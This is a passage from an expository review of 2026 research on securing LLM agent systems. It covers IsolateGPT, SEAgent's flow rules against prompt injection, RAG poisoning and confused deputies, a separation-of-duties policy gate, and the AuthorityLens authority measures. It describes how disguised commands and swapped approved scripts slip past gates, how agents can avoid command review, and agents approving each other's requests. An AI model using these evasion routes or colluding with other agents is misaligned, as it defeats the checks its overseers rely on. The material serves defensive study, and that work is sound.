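Wu and colleagues emphasise that the added time was under 30% for 75.73% of requests, but 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none. The last row is a better guide for agents that work together, and there the time doubled. These times also leave out how long users would take to decide on permissions, because the test granted every permission automatically. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

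Much of the extra time goes to planning and to finding data in memory. The test started every spoke from scratch, so a system that keeps its spokes running should be faster.

### Five routes to privilege escalation

IsolateGPT leaves the final decision to the user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a mandatory access control system for agents, in which an administrator sets rules that neither the user nor the agent can waive. The alternative, discretionary access control, lets the owner of a file decide who may open it (*TOMOYO Linux*, 2026).

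The SEAgent paper defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. This is broader than the usual meaning. An operations agent that restarts the wrong server has escalated its privileges even if its role allows it to restart every server. Because no program can identify those minimum actions in advance, SEAgent looks for suspicious flows of information instead.

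Ji and colleagues identify five routes, including RAG poisoning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

| Route | Help-desk example | SEAgent's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A customer types malicious instructions into the chat | Separate context and memory for each user |
| Indirect prompt injection | A ticket contains instructions to change an account | A rule about untrusted tool results |
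| RAG poisoning | Somebody plants a false help page in the search index | A rule about untrusted databases |
| Confused deputy | An untrusted agent gets the operations agent to restart a server | A rule about untrusted agents |
| Untrusted agent | An agent from an outside developer calls a sensitive tool itself | The same rule about untrusted agents |

SEAgent's defence against direct injection is incomplete. Separating users stops one customer's text from entering another's session, but SEAgent has no labels for users. If a customer asks for a server restart in his own session, none of the published rules would block it. The company still needs ordinary permissions for each user. Ji and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

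### Labels, a graph and a rule

SEAgent gives each tool, agent and database a set of labels. The integrity and privacy labels follow Biba and Bell–LaPadula.

| Item | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its contents or output | General, personal |
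| Tool, agent or database | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph in which each user, agent, database and tool call is a node and each flow of information between them is an arrow. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a path that matches one of its rules. This is a form of tainting, in which a mark on untrusted data spreads to everything the data may have influenced.

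The published rule against indirect prompt injection has three parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` |
| Path | `tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B` |
| Conditions | A is external and unfiltered. B writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity. |

Suppose a stranger's ticket asks for a server restart, and the assistant forwards the request to the operations agent. The graph then contains this path:

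ticket tool → assistant → operations agent → restart tool

The ticket tool is external and unfiltered, and the restart tool executes a highly sensitive action, so the rule should block the restart no matter how the stranger worded the ticket.

The attack's path has two agents between the tools, while the published rule has one asterisk. Ji and colleagues write that the asterisk covers indirect routes, but their algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, so software that followed it exactly would miss this attack. A company should test the rule on its own agents or add a version with two asterisks.

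The labels can also mislead. SEAgent's criteria describe external tools as those that contact outside services, so someone could reasonably label a tool that reads the company's own ticket database as local. The rule would then not apply, even though strangers wrote the tickets.

The rule also blocks a legitimate password reset that begins with a ticket. The company could add an exception that names both tools and both agents, and allows the call only if the reset tool receives only a ticket number. SEAgent can enforce this condition by checking the tool's input against a pattern. It tries the most specific rules first, so the exception would take priority.

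This ordering differs from AWS's, where a `Deny` overrides every `Allow`. In SEAgent, a narrow permission can override a broad prohibition, and users can create such permissions. When a rule's goal is `ask`, the user can block the action, allow it once, or permanently allow that pattern. The rules that Ji and colleagues tested all use `deny`, but a company that uses `ask` no longer has mandatory access control in the strict sense. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

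### Starting each request afresh

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' context after each request. If it kept only the graph, an old web search could trigger a false alarm when the user later asked for a photo. If it kept only the context, a malicious search result could influence the next request without appearing in the graph.

Some requests depend on earlier ones, so the SEMemory component saves the user's requests and the results from tools and databases, along with their sources. When a new request arrives, a model picks the relevant entries by number. Software then copies them into the agent's context and adds their sources to the new graph. The model can't rewrite an entry, so it can't paraphrase untrusted text into something that looks trusted. Each agent and each user has a separate memory.

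A gap remains because each entry records only its immediate source. Suppose an agent reads a web page and sends the text to a summarising tool labelled "trusted". SEMemory would save the summary as that tool's output. When the agent retrieves the summary for a later request, the graph would show the trusted tool but not the web page.

### Attack results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT and with an agent with no defence. They used two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and added RAG poisoning to the first. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with a range where they report several kinds of harm.

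| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, misuse of an app | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, theft of data | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| RAG poisoning through the hub | 49.67–80.00% | 42.98–54.55% | 0% |
| RAG poisoning through a spoke | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–5.88% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

RAG poisoning worked on IsolateGPT because a model writes the hub's plan, and IsolateGPT uses that plan to decide which requests are suspicious. When the model read a poisoned document, the attacker's action could become part of the plan. Some attacks also worked through a spoke without an app, because IsolateGPT didn't properly check that spoke's permissions.

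SEAgent's zero attack success rates come from tests under favourable conditions, because Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind and had people correct the labels. For untrusted agents and confused deputies, they found no large benchmark and used a case study instead. In it, a web-search agent from an outside developer sent a trusted agent a request to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocked the call. The attack most like the one on the help desk therefore has no measured success rate.

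### False blocks and running costs

Ji and colleagues tested performance on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks. They rewrote each conversation as a single request and turned SEMemory off.

| Measure | Tools per task | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls | 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| | 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| | 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
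| Legitimate tasks flagged as attacks | 1 | – | 5.26% | 0% |
| | 2 | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| | 3 or more | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |
| Time per task | 1 | 10.80 s | 21.98 s | 9.00 s |
| | 2 | 10.43 s | 34.08 s | 11.16 s |
| | 3 or more | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

IsolateGPT did much worse in Ji and colleagues' tests than in its own developers' tests, where isolation did not reduce accuracy. Ji and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but their tasks are closer to real work than the developers' letter-typing tasks. The false alarms matter especially for IsolateGPT because it relies on users to heed its warnings.

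SEAgent's average accuracy on the original conversations was 68.29% with SEMemory on, compared with 72.97% without a defence. On tasks with two tools, accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, although Ji and colleagues see "no noticeable degradation". A one-tool task took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. They attribute the extra time to SEMemory's fixed overhead, which has a larger relative effect on short conversations.

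They also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents. SEAgent completed more of the goals than a system without a defence (74.24% against 71.97% for travel, and 63.11% against 52.46% for mortgages). It used 32% fewer tokens for travel and 39% fewer for mortgages. They applied no labels or blocking rules in this test because the tools were simulated, so the results show that SEMemory can save tokens, but not how often SEAgent would block legitimate work between agents. SEAgent's checks took less than a hundredth of a second.

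### Where each design does badly

Compartments limit what an agent can access, while flow rules limit what it may do after reading something. IsolateGPT relies on compartments, so it is weak when untrusted text and sensitive data are in the same one. If a user asks an e-mail app to answer her new messages, a malicious message could contain instructions to include the contents of an older message in the reply. No request goes to another spoke, so the only remaining safeguard is the user's approval before the reply is sent.

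SEAgent has trouble when untrusted text is supposed to determine a sensitive action. For example, a homeowner might ask an agent to let his daughter in, using the ID number in her latest message. Ji and colleagues used this task to attack CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. An attacker's message substituted his own ID without changing the sequence. SEAgent's rule would keep out both the attacker and the daughter.

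*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches by adding flow labels to least-privilege access control, since a yes-or-no check on a tool can't track information across many steps.

### The work of labelling

Ji and colleagues argue that a model can do most of the labelling that flow rules require, in reply to the common objection that somebody has to label every tool and may get it wrong. They had OpenAI's o1 and human reviewers label 80 tools separately, and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the rule against indirect injection would not have covered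 that tool.

Labels also stay fixed while the agents run, so decisions are predictable, but the labels don't reflect changes in what a tool returns. Having a model decide each case would be more flexible, but *MetaPermit* (2026) warns that such decisions can vary between runs.

Two later designs reduce the work in other ways. *APPA* (2026) lets a company label its tools gradually. It keeps a list of unlabelled sources and allows an action only if it would also pass with complete labels. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses the organisation's existing permissions instead of separate labels. It applies the intersection rule from the Supabase section, but also counts everyone whose text influenced the action. If a stranger's ticket asks for a server restart, Conflux refuses because the stranger has no permission to restart servers. Its proof of safety assumes an accurate record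 of every influence. If a trusted employee copies the stranger's text into a new document and the record names only her, the protection fails. The tests published so far involve only reading data, so they don't show how well Conflux blocks harmful actions.

### Taint that spreads and work that stops

Another objection is that one untrusted document can taint everything that follows. In ordinary software, a tracker can often follow data through the program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that this method doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an agent may paraphrase or summarise the data, or use it only to choose the next tool. The cautious solution is to treat the whole session as suspect, as under Biba's low-water mark.

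SEAgent limits the spread of taint by clearing everything after each request. This works well for short requests, but an overnight job that reads a malicious page in its first minute could stay tainted until morning.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far labels spread when nothing removes them. In the main tests, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label and passed it on with its messages. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central agent, rather than directly between agents, raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points.

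Using more agents reduced the spread but created more connections to monitor, and the number of connections can grow as quickly as the number of paths between AgentCore's wildcard roles. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, which supports a division like the one between the assistant and the operations agent. No arrangement reliably prevented the loss. The simulation used no language models, and it counted every call under a sensitive label as a loss, though a real policy might allow some of them.

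Ji and colleagues answer the related complaint about blocked work by pointing to their two false alarms in API-Bank. Both occurred when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and under their own criteria, material from public channels counts as unfiltered. Trusting it would reopen the route that the rule was meant to close. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that flow-control systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations closely.

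Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest changing the order of work instead. An agent can finish a sensitive action before it reads an untrusted document, or read the document in a separate session. This helps when the two tasks are independent, but not when an operations agent needs a customer's description of a slow payroll page to decide which server to restart. The customer has no permission to restart servers, so Conflux would block the restart in any order. The company would need an approved way to lift the restriction, such as having an engineer read the ticket and order the restart herself.

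## Two 2026 studies of splitting authority among agents

If an engineer has to order the restart, the agent that read the ticket can't restart the server by itself. This is separation of duties, an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Unlike privilege separation, it makes a single operation depend on two parties, like Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys.

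A company with many agents may want software to fill both positions. Two preprints from September 2026 are relevant to whether that works. One tests a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, and the other measures how often current coding agents need a second participant.

### Four roles between an agent and the machine

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, puts four roles between an agent and the operating system:

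1. The planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The policy gate compares the action with 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve, and silence counts as a refusal.
3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is an ordinary program, much like OpenSSH's monitor, and the agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log. Jing assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent produces.

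Coding agents usually act by writing commands for a shell, the program that runs typed commands. An agent can write the same deletion in many ways, such as by changing the form of the file's path or using another programming language, so a gate that searches the text for forbidden commands will miss some of them. Jing's gate therefore also accepts structured intents, which are records with an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and arguments of set types. The gate can compare these fields with its rules without interpreting a command. This helps but isn't enough by itself, since 4 of 18 attempts to evade the rules still got past a version of the gate that accepted only structured intents.

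Each approval allows one run of the exact file that was approved. The gate records the approved file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The executor recomputes the hash before running the file to check that it matches, and then marks the approval as used.

Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get a script approved and then replace its contents. In a live test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. Another version did not limit approvals to a single use and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

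### From 98.3% to 7.7%

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, which leaves 117. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of those 117 that a system permits. The table shows five of the eight versions tested.

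| Version | Disguised actions permitted |
|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 (98.3%) |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) |
| All four roles, with the check on the file's bytes | 36 of 117 (30.8%) |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The check on the file's bytes protects approvals, so it made no difference here. On the 31 attacks that targeted approvals, it raised the number blocked from 19 to 28.

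The sandbox, which limits where a program may write, stopped 27 of the 36 actions that the four roles had let through, and a company could use a sandbox without separating any duties. Jing makes the same point and warns against crediting the architecture with the whole improvement.

The 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous actions. Jing reports a separate "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the final version, which would match 17 of those 74 cases.

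Both rates count every "ask" verdict as permission, on the assumption that the agent approves its own requests. That is a cautious way to judge an agent that runs unattended, but it means the study measures the gate and the sandbox, not how much a separate approver would add.

The same assumption affects the comparison with models that had only a written instruction. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave each model 150 cases five times. They permitted 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the 59 disguised actions, respectively. But GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls, and a person answering those requests might have refused some of them. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against relying on an instruction. All five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of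 the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

### The same rate from different failures

The sandbox in the 7.7% result was simulated. Jing wrote rules to predict what the real one would refuse, then checked them by running 94 of the disguised actions against a copy of the deployed system. Of these, 66 gave a usable test of the sandbox, and five took effect:

5 ÷ 66 = 7.6%

None of the five actions the simulation predicted was among the five that took effect. The similar totals are therefore partly luck, and they confirm the simulation less closely than they appear to.

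In the simulation, a sandbox that blocked writing to a file was assumed to block deleting it too. The real sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the agent's workspace, but blocked deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. One of the five actions deleted a decoy file on another volume without an error message. Three others deleted files inside the workspace, and the result of the fifth was unclear because of files the agent had created.

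The real sandbox still made a large difference. When Jing turned it off, 45 of 88 actions went from refused to executed, and none changed in the other direction. A company can therefore put much more trust in the finding that the sandbox matters than in the exact figure of 7.7%.

Jing, the only author, designed the system, the rules and the benchmark, and all the tests ran on one Windows computer. The preprint had not completed peer review. In its favour, Jing fixed the benchmark before testing any version and reports failures that make the system look worse. The tests found four faults that design reviews had missed. One made the system seem safer, because a programming error made two kinds of request always fail and the gate recorded the failures as denials. Another affected the auditor. Until Jing added a lock, the log lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32%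 when eight did.

### What the gate would do to 1,000 actions

The final version refused 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing found that five of these refusals were errors in the simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. Excluding those five, it refused 6 of 54, or 11.1%.

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful:

- Harmful actions that pass: 10 × 0.077 ≈ 0.8
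- Legitimate actions refused: 990 × 0.111 ≈ 110

Without the gate, nearly all 10 harmful actions would run. With it, fewer than one would run, but about 110 of the 119 refusals would be mistakes. Harmful actions are so rare in this example that even a modest error rate on legitimate ones produces most of the refusals. Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. A company would probably accept 110 mistaken refusals to save its customer database, but not to prevent nine misplaced files.

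The false-denial rate is also uncertain because there were only 54 ordinary tasks. Jing's 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%, or 51 to 220 refusals of legitimate tasks. A simple repair could lower the number, because the gate itself refused no ordinary tasks. The six refusals arose because the sandbox allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did.

Real mixes of actions may differ from the benchmark in either direction. If the 10 harmful actions were openly dangerous, about two would get through at the 23.0% rate. An attacker can also keep trying. The gate always returns the same answer for the same action, so anyone who finds one of the nine disguises that work can reuse it.

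### Counting who has to take part

A system can have several roles on paper while one agent can still do everything. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to detect this. (Their co-author is Huihao Jing, while Qishuai Jing wrote the first study.) They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and work out which groups of participants can bring each one about. A participant can be a person or an agent, and a group counts only if it needs every one of its members. They then calculate three measures:

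- **System Authority** is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- **Authority Separation** is the smallest number of participants that an achievable outcome needs, averaged over those outcomes.
- **Principal Authority** is a score for one participant. For each listed outcome, the participant gets 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average.

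Three imaginary banks show the difference. Each has a case handler for complaints, and the only listed outcome is paying a client compensation.

| Bank | Who can pay | System Authority | Authority Separation | Handler's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the handler has no access to payments | Nobody | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| B: the handler can pay directly | The handler alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: the handler requests, a reviewer approves | Both together | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

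Suppose bank B adds a second handler with the same access. Either handler can pay alone, so Authority Separation stays at 1 and both score 1. Chen and colleagues call adding agents who can each act alone authority replication, and distinguish it from authority separation, used at bank C, where more agents must act together. Banks B and C each have two employees on the case, but at bank B a thief needs to corrupt only one, and can choose either.

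### What three coding agents allow

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, using a list of 599 outcomes. The table shows how many outcomes need one, two or three participants in seven of the configurations.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One | Two | Three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
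| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |

For Codex's approval mode, the last column comes from

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 ≈ 1.47

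The names of the settings are a poor guide to what they do. Codex's Full Access setting mainly removes the need for user involvement in 279 outcomes, and adds only two outcomes to what Codex can achieve. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the built-in file editor, but the agent can still run shell commands, so it can achieve the same outcomes as in Build. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the shell, which reduces the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

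Adding agents often duplicated authority. When Codex starts more assistants, each inherits the first one's permissions and can act independently of the first. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is for looking through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own.

These figures reflect what is possible in particular versions of the software, not what is likely, and every outcome counts equally, however harmful. An outcome may need fewer participants than Chen and colleagues report if they overlooked a way to reach it.

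### When a second agent adds safety

The usual argument for a second agent is that an attacker would have to fool both. This argument holds only if the second agent can't carry out the action alone, its approval is required, and it doesn't fail on the same input as the first.

A reviewer with powers of its own fails the first of these conditions. In its automatic mode, Codex replaces the user with a reviewing agent called Guardian, which has a "read-only" profile. Chen and colleagues found that Guardian could cause 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but 27 changed something, such as cancelling uncommitted changes through an open database connection. The profile restricts Guardian's access to files but doesn't cover connections it already has. A company that adds such a reviewer to protect secrets also adds another agent that can read them, so the reviewer should only be able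 to return a verdict.

An agent needs approval for an outcome only if every way of reaching it requires approval. Chen and colleagues found ways to delete files in both Codex and OpenCode that could avoid the usual command review. In Codex, the sandbox still protected files outside the workspace, so the agent needed approval to delete those. OpenCode doesn't sandbox its commands, so the agent could delete such files without approval. Chen and colleagues reported these routes privately to both developers before publishing. Jing also found that the sandbox caught many actions that the gate had missed.

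The most reliable place to require approval is the system that makes the change. In the help desk, the account system could reject any change that arrives without a valid approval from the reviewer, whichever agent sent it. GitHub Agentic Workflows gets a similar effect by giving write access only to a separate job. The two agents also shouldn't be able to approve each other's requests. Jing quotes an industry analysis in which Kovrr observes that a person can't approve their own request but agents can "by routing through each other". Jing does not test for such collusion.

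### Two agents built on one model

AuthorityLens doesn't test whether both agents fail on the same input, which is the hardest condition to check. It counts a careless reviewer the same as a careful one, and a copy of the first agent the same as a different model.

If the two agents failed independently, the gain would be large. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 10% of harmful actions. Together they would accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

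0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured such correlations on forecasting questions. The average was 0.679 between agents built on the same model and 0.396 between agents built on different ones. At those correlations, the pair would accept 7.1% of harmful actions if they shared a model and 4.6% if they didn't. These percentages are only illustrative, because forecasting mistakes may not resemble security mistakes, but they show how quickly the benefit shrinks as correlation rises. By the study's estimate, ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

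Models also seem especially lenient towards their own mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. Checking helped least when a model checked its own work and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias in all six models it tested on questions about medical images, even though each check was done in a fresh conversation that hid which model had written the answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself.

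The easiest way to create a second agent is to start a fresh conversation. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then compared pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. The paper has a single author, and nobody checked by hand the program that decided which errors counted as found.

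Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixing models did not remove the risks it studied, including correlated errors.

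All of these studies measure mistakes made without an attacker, and none tests whether a prompt injection that works on one agent also works on a reviewer running the same model. There is reason to expect worse results under attack, because an attacker can choose the input. If both agents read the ticket and run on the same model, the attacker can try texts on a separate copy of that model until one works in both roles. If the reviewer runs on a different model, the attacker has to find a text that works on both models.

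The reviewer's input may matter as much as its model. For the slow payroll page, the reviewer could receive only the name of the server to restart and that server's performance records. It could then check whether the server was slow without reading anything the customer wrote.
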